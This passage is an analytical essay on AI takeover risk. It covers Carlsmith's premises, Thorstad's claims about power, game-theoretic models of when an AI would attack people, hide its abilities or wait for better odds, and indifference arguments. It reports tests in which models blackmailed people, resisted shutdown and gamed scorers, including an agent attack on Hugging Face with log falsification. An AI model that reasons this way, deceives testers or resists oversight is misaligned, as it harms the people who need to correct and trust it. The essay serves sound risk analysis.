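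Disenfranchisement is harder to judge because people could still be comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues describe *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay rich while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. They would count this as an enormous loss even if living standards never fell, because people could no longer direct resources towards goals they chose. Someone who cares only about how well people live might disagree. Bales imagines an extreme version in which people keep a flourishing Earth while AI uses the rest of the galaxy, and he leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment.

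Delegating decisions to AI doesn't by itself disempower people permanently, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* People may still have the right to decide, other systems they could switch to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A country that let AI run its railways could still have all of these. If it had lost them across its whole economy and government, its citizens' comfort would depend on systems they could no longer correct. Bales notes that disenfranchisement would also remove a safeguard against extinction, because people who want humanity to survive now make many important decisions.

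## Whether instrumental goals alone would lead to catastrophe

Gradual disempowerment could happen without any AI system intending it, but an AI might also take power from people on purpose, as a means to another goal. Suppose an AI wants to finish a long experiment that its owners plan to cancel. Even if it has no hostility toward them, it could protect the experiment by making them unable to cancel it. Bales and colleagues describe this motive more generally, saying that AI systems might disempower people to limit their interference. If so, an instrumental goal could lead to catastrophe even when the final goal had nothing to do with people.

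### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, turned this worry into an argument with six premises and assigned a probability to each. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at some work that brings power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. The argument doesn't depend on very rapid self-improvement or on one system dominating the world.

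| What happens by 2070 | Probability if everything above it is true |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them. | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use. | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% |
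| This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered. | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures. | 95% |

The figures multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Someone who now considers the first two rows certain would get about 10% from his other four figures.

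Carlsmith describes these numbers as unstable. When he tried low and high guesses for every premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He adds that the people he talks to most about the subject are heavily selected for being worried about it. But his method leaves out catastrophes in which one of the premises is false, so the true risk could be higher than he calculates.

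The 40% in the third row reflects a distinction between misalignment and power-seeking. Carlsmith imagines an AI that manages an electrical grid and, during certain storms, wrongly sends power to only one of two towns. That could do serious harm, but the AI isn't trying to gain anything or to stop engineers from correcting it. He thinks developers might manage to train systems not to seek power even if other faults remain. If they failed, the AI would work against the people trying to correct it, unlike an ordinary accident such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup.

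### Three claims about power

Thorstad thinks arguments like Carlsmith's need a much stronger claim about power than their supporters have established. He separates three claims:

- *Usefulness.* Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- *Pursuit.* A wide range of agents would pursue power.
- *Takeover.* A wide range of agents would pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

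An agent can pursue some power without pursuing it by every means or seeking permanent control over humanity. Thorstad, for example, hopes his employer will keep paying him every month, so he does pursue power, but his other values stop him from robbing a bank to get it. Very few people want permanent control over humanity, partly because they fear failing but also because most find the idea unappealing.

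We can judge whether something is useful for a goal by considering that goal alone. Showing that an agent will pursue it is harder, because agents usually have several goals, and an action that serves one may be ruled out by another. If a robbery would bring Thorstad money worth 10 to him but violate values worth 50, the money would be useful, but stealing it would be a mistake by his own standards. Showing that an agent will take over is harder still, because that also depends on how much power it wants and what it will sacrifice to get it.

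As Thorstad points out, evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown wouldn't show that they would try to disempower people. It would show that an AI already trying to do so would be hard to stop. The theorems about instrumental convergence have the same limitation, since an agent could want power, as the theorems define it, in order to save whales.

Carlsmith replies that people's ambitions are modest in large part because of their circumstances. Most people don't try to start a billion-dollar company, because they would be so unlikely to succeed, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A very capable AI might find many kinds of power as easy to acquire as that cheque.

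This is a good argument that an AI would pursue easy power but a weaker one that it would take over, because picking up the cheque hurts nobody. Many people would leave it on the pavement if cashing it would ruin every family in the next town. Easy power would be dangerous in this way only if the AI had no such scruples, or very weak ones.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to the picture of an AI with one overriding goal that determines everything else it does. An agent with many values has to compromise between them, and the paper argues that these compromises help intelligence cope with an unpredictable world. However, having many values protects people only if some of those values concern people. An AI that wanted theorems, paperclips and stamps would have to divide its resources among them, but more resources would help with all three.

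### When takeover is most plausible

The argument that an AI would take over is strongest if its goals have no upper limit and it already has close to absolute power. Thorstad uses the term *rapid swamping* for a goal that an AI could realistically pursue far enough that, by its own values, the benefit would outweigh the harm of disempowering people. Suppose an AI counts human disempowerment as a loss of 1,000 units and each extra data centre as a gain of one. It will accept human disempowerment in exchange for 1,001 data centres if the gains never diminish, but never if all the data centres in the universe could be worth no more than 500 units to it.

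A limited goal doesn't always remove the incentive to take over. Suppose an AI that gives people no weight wants only to prove one theorem and has a 99% chance of doing so. Controlling the world would raise that chance to 99.9%, because nobody could interrupt it. The AI would gain from attempting a takeover only if the attempt had at least a 99.1% chance of success, since 0.991 × 0.999 is about 0.99. An AI that expected to achieve a million times as much by controlling the world would need only about a one-in-a-million chance. Both calculations assume that an AI achieves nothing if its takeover fails.

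So an AI with a limited goal would need to be almost certain of winning, while one with an unlimited goal might gamble. Ambitious people are also a poor guide to how a far more powerful AI would behave because, as Tarsney points out, nobody today can hope for absolute power.

An AI might never consider a takeover, just as most people shopping for groceries never consider stealing them. Carlsmith thinks training could produce such a habit, but he questions how reliable it would be. The AI would understand how power would help it and would have to leave that fact out of its plans every time.

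### The choice an AI would face

An AI that did consider attacking people would have to compare the result with what it could achieve peacefully. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) expresses the comparison as

Δ = V_conf − V_no-conf,

where V_conf is the value to the AI of confronting people and V_no-conf is the value of not doing so. If Δ is positive, the AI prefers to attack even when people trust it.

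To see what determines Δ, let *V* be what the AI could achieve alone without interference, and let *T* be what human cooperation would add. If it stays peaceful, people stop it with probability *s*. If it attacks, it wins with probability *p*, the fighting costs it *C*, and victory brings extra resources worth *R*. Losing leaves it with nothing. It does better by attacking if

p(V − C + R) > (1 − s)(V + T).

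In the table, *V* is 100 and *C* is 20. Human cooperation is worth 25 in every column except the third, where it is worth nothing. Victory brings extra resources, worth 100, only in the last column.

| Chance that people stop a peaceful AI | Chance of winning needed to make an attack worthwhile | The same if cooperation is worthless | The same if victory brings extra resources |
|---|---|---|---|
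| 10% | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough | 63% |
| 50% | 78% | 63% | 35% |
| 90% | 16% | 13% | 7% |

Going to war with people who are unlikely to interfere isn't worthwhile for an AI, even if it is sure to win. If people will almost certainly stop it, the AI has little to lose, so even a small chance of victory is enough to make fighting worthwhile. Clark treats people's power to override an AI as a disadvantage to it whatever its goal, but the table shows that the disadvantage must be large before fighting people is the best way to avoid it.

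An AI's desire to prevent interference would be most dangerous if the AI could defeat people but still had something to fear from them, as in Bales's Goldilocks zone, or if it had a temporary advantage and expected people to catch up. An AI far stronger than everyone else would have more reason to attack for resources than for safety.

An AI's chance of winning a conflict with people would depend on much more than its intelligence. Carlsmith notes that an AI might copy itself, survive attacks that would kill people, and leave its enemies unsure where to retaliate. People would have the advantage of a world whose infrastructure is built around their needs.

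An AI might do better to wait than to attack now or give up. Suppose it has a 40% chance of winning today and expects an 80% chance in five years. If people have a 10% chance each year of stopping it first, it has a 59% chance of lasting five years and a 47% chance of eventually winning, so it should wait. If the yearly risk is 15%, waiting gives it only a 35% chance of winning, so it should attack now. Carlsmith warns that a misaligned system waiting for better odds could behave well for a long time after its release. Its good record would then be weak evidence about what it would do once it had more power.

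All these figures leave out any concern the AI might have for people. If it regarded their disempowerment as a loss of 200 units, victory with the extra resources would be worth 180 − 200 = −20, and an attack would not be justified even if victory were certain. The same reasoning applies in Thorstad's bank robbery example.

### Salib and Goldstein's game

People can respond to what they expect an AI to do, and their response changes its choice. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models this as a game between people and human-level AI systems with somewhat different goals. Under today's law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. If the AI shares 40% of the company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI then has reason to resist, and its resistance gives the company and the government more reason to shut it down.

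They conclude that both sides are probably in a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked. Threatening the AI with punishment would hardly help, because it already expects people to switch it off.

Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a legal right not to be switched off would prevent conflict, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI became more capable, and because it would benefit AI systems mainly at people's expense. They propose instead letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. For example, someone might give an AI computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Each side would get something it valued more than what it gave up, and war would end future deals like this.

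A contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would not work, because if one side broke it, the other might not survive to sue. But courts could enforce small agreements, and billions of those could make peace valuable enough that neither side would want to attack.

The following illustrative payoffs, which are the same for people and AI, show the effect. Future trade adds 5 to the value of peace.

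| What the two sides do | AI's payoff without trade | AI's payoff with trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay peaceful | 3 | 8 |
| Only the AI attacks | 4 | 4 |
| Only people attack | 0 | 0 |
| Both attack | 1 | 1 |

Without trade, the AI does better by attacking whether people are peaceful (4 instead of 3) or attack (1 instead of 0). With trade, it prefers peace if people are peaceful, but still prefers to attack if they attack. Peace and war are therefore both stable outcomes, as in the confrontation model above when Δ is negative. In this example, the AI should stay peaceful if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that people will. Even with trade, a false alarm could start a war.

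### Objections to the game

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) criticises games in which each side moves once and must either attack or surrender. Such games leave out gestures of good faith, and experiments show that fairness and reciprocity, as well as self-interest, influence people's choices. This objection applies to Salib and Goldstein's picture of the present, but less to their remedy, which relies on repeated deals. Nobody knows whether AI systems would reciprocate as people do.

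A more serious problem is that trade could make an AI stronger. Property would let it buy computers, robots and influence, so *p* in the earlier formula might rise faster than the value of cooperation. Once the AI no longer needed anything people could sell, it would lose its reason to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein reply that comparative advantage could keep human work valuable for much longer than many people expect. They also accept that these rights are "not a panacea" and that catastrophic conflict could still happen.

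*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a similar bargain, under which AI systems would own their weights and the computing power they need. It considers whether a superintelligent system would stay loyal after getting these rights, and replies that AI systems would want the agreement's protection from each other as well as from people. That is plausible if many AI systems have roughly equal power, but a system that could defeat all the others would have little use for it.

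Salib and Goldstein's remedy also works better if each side knows what the other can do. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models an AI that can hide its abilities. People don't know whether it is aligned, and they would halt any system they knew to be highly capable. Suppose continued operation is worth 10 to the AI, hiding reduces its payoff by 1, and tests detect hiding 30% of the time. Hiding its abilities then gives the AI an average payoff of 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, compared with 0 for revealing them. Tests would have to detect hiding at least 90% of the time to remove the incentive.

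In this model, an aligned AI has even more reason than a misaligned one to hide its abilities, because it also values the benefits people would get from its work. Hiding them would therefore not show that an AI was misaligned. People could reduce the incentive to hide by promising not to halt every capable system, but they would then have to tolerate some dangerous ones.

The same model compares aligned AI systems, which give people a share of their resources, with misaligned ones, which keep everything except what they lose in penalties. If an aligned system gives away 10% each round and a misaligned one expects to lose 4%, the misaligned one has more left to invest. If both start with equal resources and grow in proportion to what they keep, the misaligned system will have about 3.6 times as much after 20 rounds. Contracts might prevent a war but still leave the least generous systems with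 most of the power.

The game therefore gives good reason to think that conflict isn't inevitable and that how people treat AI could affect the outcome. Its remedy is most convincing for systems that can do valuable work but still need people, and least convincing for systems with near-absolute power.

### From an attack to a catastrophe

An AI's decision to attack would not be enough to cause a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the path to catastrophe into steps that each need their own evidence. The AI's behaviour must have serious effects in the real world, the damage must spread, and attempts to stop it must fail. Even a disaster that wrecked civilisation would not be permanent if people could recover. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between human extinction, permanent disempowerment and irreversible collapse, in which survivors can never rebuild a viable civilisation.

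Extinction is the hardest of these outcomes to establish. People live in so many places and conditions that some could survive an unprecedented disaster and adapt. An AI that attacked only to prevent interference would have little reason to hunt down scattered survivors who couldn't threaten it, and more reason to keep them from regaining power. Instrumental goals alone therefore give more reason to fear permanent disempowerment than extinction, though killing people might be the easiest way for some systems to prevent interference.

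Sienicki and Sienicki also stress that AI could cause any of these outcomes without hating people, but they do not claim that every capable AI must seek power.

### Evidence from simulations

Carlsmith describes an early example of instrumental behaviour, in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players in a game of hide-and-seek. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for finding them, but both teams learned to take control of movable blocks and ramps. This supports the claim that controlling resources is useful for other goals and, in a very simple world, the claim that AI systems will pursue such control. It has no bearing on whether AI systems would take over, because the game had no people to disempower and nothing in training discouraged the players from taking the blocks.

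Later tests used language models in more realistic settings. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers ordinary business goals at fictional companies. The scenarios then revealed that the company planned to replace the model or adopt aims that conflicted with the model's own. Models from every developer sometimes responded with harmful acts such as blackmail or leaking confidential information. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to succeed, and they reported no such behaviour in real use. The results support the idea that influence is useful for pursuing other goals, and they show that some models will seek it over a particular person when they have few alternatives, but they don't show that the models sought lasting power.

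In the same year, Palisade Research told models that their computer would shut down before they had finished a set of mathematics problems. Some models interfered with the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the instructions were ambiguous, because the models also had orders to complete the problems. When they stated clearly that shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied. The original result is therefore better evidence that the models were confused about which order to follow than that they had a drive to survive. At most, it supports the claim that staying on is useful for pursuing a goal, since it would have helped the models finish the problems.

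*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers often relied on striking anecdotes and read human meanings into what the animals did. Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in studies of AI and call for proper control conditions and clearer theories. The comparison is a good reason to distrust a single dramatic transcript, though it doesn't show that AI is safe. The models in these studies are also old by now, so their failures and successes are weak evidence about the newest systems.

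### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them. Researchers had not written a scenario to tempt the agents into the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

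The agents were taking a test of hacking skills, and errors in the test made some tasks impossible. Many agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some also ran experiments that helped the group but put their own scores at risk, and many worked on ways to falsify the records of their actions.

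The incident strongly supports the usefulness claim, because information and access were useful even to agents whose only goal was to pass a test. It also supports the pursuit claim better than the simulations do, because the agents harmed an outside company to get what they were after. Thorstad is reassured that language models can explain why a harmful shortcut is wrong, but these agents recognized that they were exceeding their task and continued.

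It is harder to tell how wide a range of agents would behave like this. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them. Many of the others never found the discussion or had tasks they could solve honestly, so they may never have faced the same choice. The attackers also encouraged and instructed each other, and one sent out hundreds of assignments, so their behavior is much weaker evidence than 700 independent decisions would be. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

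Nothing METR reported suggests that the agents wanted to disempower humanity, so the incident isn't direct evidence that AI would try to take over. But it makes narrow, apparently harmless goals less reassuring, since one such goal led agents to cooperate in a serious attack. METR's evidence is also limited, because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse the enormous transcripts.

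According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances. Researchers could learn more about takeover by repeating the situation in a sealed simulation and letting the agents obtain a passing score early. If the agents then stopped, they would have been seeking access only to pass the test. It would be much stronger evidence for Thorstad's third claim than the Hugging Face attack has provided if they kept expanding their control even when they could see that this was harming people.

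## Whether indifference alone would lead to catastrophe

An AI that never tried to control or attack anyone could still ruin people by using up the resources they need to live. A company that drains a marsh to build a warehouse harms the frogs because it wants the land, not because it has anything against them. According to Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, nearly all careful accounts of superintelligence attribute the danger to indifference and reject the malevolent machines of films.

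### What the argument needs

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the idea its best-known wording in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), where he described an AI with no feelings about people either way: "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Stuart Russell compares people to gorillas, whose future depends on what people do because people became more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argued in their 2025 book that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, make a similar comparison with chimpanzees in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* Chimpanzees are endangered even though few people wish them harm and many try to protect them. People want land and timber, and having plenty of land doesn't stop them from wanting more. But chimpanzees survive, partly because some people care about them,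 so the comparison supports a steep decline better than it supports extinction.

Indifference takes away one reason to spare people without supplying a reason to harm them. A chess program is indifferent to people and harms nobody. For harm to follow, the AI must also have a use for something people depend on, the power to take it, and no other reason to leave it alone. An AI that weighs these considerations takes a resource if

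B > C + L + V,

where *B* is what it would gain by using the resource, *C* is the cost of taking it, including any resistance, *L* is the trade with people it would lose, and *V* is the value it places on people keeping the resource. Indifference means only that *V* is zero. Suppose covering a country's farmland with machines would bring an AI 100 units, taking the land would cost 30, and the farmers' work is worth 80. The AI leaves the land alone. If robots later do most of that work and the farmers' contribution falls to 10, the AI takes it, though its attitude to the farmers hasn't changed.

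*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines a much stronger claim, that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. According to the argument, nobody can specify human values perfectly, and a slightly wrong goal gives an AI reason to rearrange its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as material. People need their bodies and environment to survive, so enough rearrangement would kill them. Restrictions would fail, on this argument, because a sufficiently powerful AI could act through people, build copies of itself or dismantle whatever was restraining it.

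Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the claim is true, and it depends heavily on the words "to the extreme". An AI that placed no value on data centres beyond a certain number would have no reason to pursue them to the extreme.

Nobody can safely test by experiment whether an AI's indifference alone would lead to catastrophe. A mathematical model of the question would have to include people who can die, surroundings the AI can take apart and restrictions it can tamper with, yet remain simple enough to solve. The three-room world that Turner and colleagues used to study power includes none of those three things. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that present scientific methods may be unable to detect the danger, if it is real. We can at least use physics to calculate how much industry it would take to make Earth uninhabitable in one particular way.

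### Heat from machines

Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back to space. The power a warm body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so its temperature rises with the fourth root of the power it must get rid of. If machines add heat equal to a fraction *h* of the absorbed sunlight, then

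new temperature / old temperature = (1 + h)^(1/4).

Temperatures here are in kelvins, which start from absolute zero. Earth radiates to space as if it were at about 255 kelvins, or −18 °C. With *h* at 10%, the ratio is 1.024, which raises this temperature by about 6 °C, to 261 kelvins. The ground would warm by about as much before feedbacks such as melting ice and extra water vapour, which would probably warm it further.

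People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts of power, so machine heat at the 10% level would require 600 times as much.

| Machine heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Multiple of today's energy use | Doublings from today | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 5.9 | 0.6 °C |
| 10% | 600 | 9.2 | 6 °C |
| 100% | 6,000 | 12.6 | 48 °C |

If energy use grew 3% a year, it would reach the 10% level in a little over 200 years. Self-copying machines that doubled in number every three years would reach it in about 28 years, and ones that doubled every year would need just over nine. The danger therefore depends on whether a self-copying industry is possible and whether it would keep growing on Earth instead of moving into space.

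The calculation applies to nuclear power, fusion and energy beamed down from space. Solar panels on the ground would add little heat, because they mostly use sunlight that Earth would have absorbed anyway, but an AI that relied on them would need the land. Even if panels covered every continent and turned a quarter of the light into electricity, they would supply only about half the power in the 10% row.

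An AI would have some interest in keeping its computers cool. The theoretical minimum energy for erasing a piece of data is proportional to absolute temperature, so 6 °C of warming would raise it by about 2%. Cooling would also become harder. These effects are modest compared with the loss of a harvest, and they give the AI little reason to limit warming to a level that suits wheat.

In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI might boil away the oceans as coolant. Machine heat at the 10% level would take about 10,000 years to do that, even if none of the heat escaped to space. Crops would fail and the heat would become lethal to people long before then.

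### The cost of sparing Earth

The Sun produces so much energy that Earth's share hardly registers. For a planet of radius *R* at distance *d* from the Sun, the share is

πR² / 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Some people who want AI to advance as fast as possible conclude that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone, since it could find everything it needed elsewhere.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky replies with an analogy. He imagines superintelligent systems building a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun. Leaving a hole to let sunlight reach Earth would reduce the energy they collect by one part in 2.2 billion. The same share of luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford to. Even if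 he spent his whole fortune on random $77 purchases, he would run out of money long before he had made most of the possible ones.

For Yudkowsky, everything depends on whether the AI wants to spare the energy to keep humans alive. If it does, the size of the Sun hardly matters, because people need so little. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion of them need 800 gigawatts, less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight Earth absorbs. Growing their food would take much more energy, but the argument still holds. An AI that doesn't care about humans at all would have no reason to give up even a small amount.

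To spare Earth, the AI would have to do more than give up some sunlight. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a gap in the shell of solar collectors would have to follow Earth around its orbit, and that the AI would need to aim the collectors' own infrared radiation away from the planet. Delay would also let the expansion of the universe carry galaxies permanently out of reach, but this loss is tiny too. The region a spacecraft could ever reach extends about 16 billion light years and shrinks by roughly one light year annually, so each year's delay loses about one part in five billion of its volume.

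Soares adds in *But why would the AI kill us?* that living things can be burned as fuel. As I recall, he estimates that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight provides in a day. If he is right, burning every forest and animal on Earth would give an AI a one-time gain of about ten days' worth of sunlight. An AI in a great hurry might want that energy, but the gain would be small.

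These losses would be small for an AI that already controls the Sun's output, but they could be large for one that has only Earth. Suppose such an AI limited the heat from its machines to the 1% level for people's sake, and this delayed its expansion into space by three years. If it valued each year 20% less than the one before, it would lose nearly half the value of everything that followed. An AI that valued all years equally would lose less than one part in a billion. Even a patient AI might be unable to wait if it feared a rival. People would therefore be in most danger early on, while the AI was still building on Earth.

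Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a single goal without a limit would make an AI want more energy, even if its other goals were modest. People want only so much oxygen, but they also want to make the world better, which has no obvious end. Even an AI whose only goal was to paint a car red could spend the rest of the universe's resources checking the colour and preventing anyone from changing it. Yudkowsky also expects commercial pressure to favour AI that wants more. If an OpenAI system escaped to the woods and lived off a one-kilowatt solar panel without bothering anyone, OpenAI would consider it a failure and build another.

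Persistence at an assigned task is different from wanting unlimited energy. Companies want persistent systems, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were persistent, but neither fact shows that an AI would want unlimited energy. The red car example also shows how weak that desire could be. Once the AI was almost certain that the car would stay red, using Earth's sunlight could make it only minutely more confident. An entirely indifferent AI might still take the sunlight, but even the slightest concern for people could be enough to stop it.

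### Slight concern for people

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued with Soares about whether AI would have even that much concern. Their exchange appears in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being “slightly ‘nice’”?*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. Christiano measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend helping weaker agents get what they want. He thinks humanity as a whole spends more than a millionth of its resources this way.

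Even a tiny share of the Sun's output is a large amount of energy. A millionth is about 2,200 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. A trillionth is too little to light the planet naturally, but it is about 19 times the energy people use today. An AI with no interest in kindness as a policy could still spare Earth because it places some value on human survival. If it values everything it could do with the Sun at 1, it will leave Earth's sunlight alone as long as it values human survival at more than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth.

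Christiano thinks it would be strange to feel sure that AI will be a million times less kind than people, the only intelligent species anyone has observed. AI systems learn by imitating people, and training rewards them for behaving kindly. He also suspects that a mind with many messy preferences could easily have a kind one among them. If it had 1,000 independent preferences, each with a 0.1% chance of being kind, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was. Tiny amounts of kindness would hinder an AI so little that training would be unlikely to remove them, though he accepts that long training on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap eventually would.

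Soares replies that an AI could satisfy people's preferences in many ways, most of them bad. For example, it might grant wishes so literally that only very careful people survived making them. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that the AI might permanently freeze human values as they stood in the 2020s, or decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They also doubt that a kind preference would stay independent of the AI's other preferences. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might similarly alter them to suit its other preferences.

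This is a strong reply to the claim that slight concern would produce a good future, but a weaker one to the claim that it would keep people alive. Many distorted forms of concern would still give an AI a reason not to overheat the planet, including some that would make life on it unpleasant.

Other commenters in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being “slightly ‘nice’”?* argue that a small preference in favour of people would help only if the AI had no larger preference that required harming them. People, for example, spend some money on protecting animals but much more on eating them. Another commenter doubts that it would be reassuring for an AI to inherit human kindness, since the same human nature produced both Gandhi and Hitler.

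Sparing Earth would require an AI to give up so little that even a remote prospect of reward might justify it. For instance, the AI might think it could be living in a simulation whose creators reward systems that spare weaker beings. If it saw a one-in-a-million chance of receiving 1% of a star's output for sparing Earth, the expected reward would be about 22 times the sunlight Earth receives. But it could equally imagine creators who reward the opposite behaviour, so the argument works only if the AI has some reason to think the first kind more likely.

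### What trade can and cannot protect

An AI that cared nothing for people might still leave them their resources if trading with them was worth more than taking those resources. The economic theory of *comparative advantage*, which David Ricardo developed in the early nineteenth century, explains why two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can do 100 units of research or 10 safety inspections in an hour, while a person can do one unit of research or one inspection.

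The AI could produce 10 units of research in the time it takes to do one inspection, while a person could produce only one unit in the time they take to do one. Both gain if the AI gives the person 5 units of research in exchange for an inspection, because the AI saves 5 units and the person gets five times what they could have produced alone.

The theory puts the price of an inspection somewhere between 1 and 10 units, but it doesn't guarantee that even 10 is enough to live on. Suppose the AI could produce 8 units of research with the land, water and energy that keep a person alive for an hour. The person can still earn enough to outbid the AI for them. If the AI then becomes twice as productive at everything, it would still give up 10 units of research to do an inspection itself, so it will still pay at most 10. But it could now produce 16 units with the person's land, water and energy,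 so the person can no longer outbid it for what they need to live, even though they work as well as before.

Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which people stopped keeping in large numbers once their work was worth less than their hay. *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but the market wage may be too low to live on. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* notes that the theory also leaves open how the two sides share the gains from trade. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* argues that anyone who claims people would always find adequate work must assume that AI could never make more profitable use of the energy, space and other inputs that people need.

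People may have more than their labour to sell. *AGI will not make labor worthless* predicts that they will not be displaced as horses were, because they are imperfect substitutes for AI, can specialise in what it does relatively badly, and own the wealth that automation creates. In the example above, someone who already owned enough land to live on wouldn't have to outbid the AI for it. Governments could also tax AI and support people who had nothing to sell. Property and public support would protect people better than wages, but only while someone enforces property rights and taxes. Yudkowsky points out that European settlers took Native Americans' land even though peaceful trade was possible.

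A common objection to the idea that AI would trade with people is that people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks the comparison is misleading. Ants could do useful work for people, such as cleaning narrow pipes, if anyone could explain the job and the reward to them. People and AI can already talk to each other. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Resources for Chapter 5* replies that people are hardly ever the most efficient solution to a problem. A company that could cheaply build ant-sized robots would have little reason to negotiate with ants.

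### Selection among machines

Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry think self-sufficient machines would eventually make Earth uninhabitable, even if the machines cared about people at first. They call their argument *substrate-needs convergence*, where the substrate is the physical material a machine is made of.

The argument starts from the fact that self-sufficient machines have to repair and replace their own parts. Those parts, and the code that runs on them, will vary because of copying errors, learning and redesign. Variants that cause more of themselves to exist will become more common, whatever anyone intended. Metal and silicon need different conditions from living bodies. For example, chip factories use extreme heat and toxic chemicals, and oxygen and moisture corrode machinery. Over a long enough period, Ellen and Landry expect the machines to change their surroundings to suit themselves.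 They argue that no control system could track all the effects of so many parts closely enough to prevent this.

The process could be very slow. A variant that started as one machine in a million and multiplied 1% faster than the rest each year would take about 1,400 years to equal them in number. With a 10% advantage it would take about 145 years.

Critics reply that machines don't have to evolve the way living things do. Software can compare every copy with a master version and discard the faulty ones, which makes copying far more accurate than biological reproduction. An AI that wanted to preserve people could also watch for harmful trends, and it might have centuries to correct them. Machines might also prefer space, which has more reliable sunlight and no oxygen or moisture. Supporters of the argument answer that some machines would stay on Earth, just as an invasive species in Australia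 wouldn't leave just because there was room elsewhere.

Accurate copying wouldn't prevent changes that came from learning or deliberate redesign, so Ellen and Landry have identified a real danger. But their claim that the outcome is inevitable requires that no possible monitoring system could control it. Being unable to predict every effect of a machine doesn't establish that, since a thermostat can keep a room at a steady temperature without predicting how the air in it moves.

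Selection might also remove an AI's slight concern for people. One commenter on LessWrong expects systems that are better at seizing resources to multiply until hardly any such concern remains, unless AI systems learn to coordinate first. The strength of this pressure depends on how much the concern slows an AI's growth. If leaving Earth its sunlight slowed growth by only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year, a variant without this concern that began as one in a million would need about 30 billion years to catch up, more than twice the present age of the universe. On Earth, where sparing people could slow growth by several percent a year, it might need a few centuries or less.

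### Extinction and loss of control

Six degrees of warming would ruin much of the world's farming and could kill billions of people, but some would probably survive in cold regions or artificial shelters. At 48 °C, almost nobody could live outside a sealed building. Sienicki and Sienicki's argument about scattered people adapting to a disaster is weaker at that temperature, and an indifferent AI wouldn't stop the warming for the survivors' sake.

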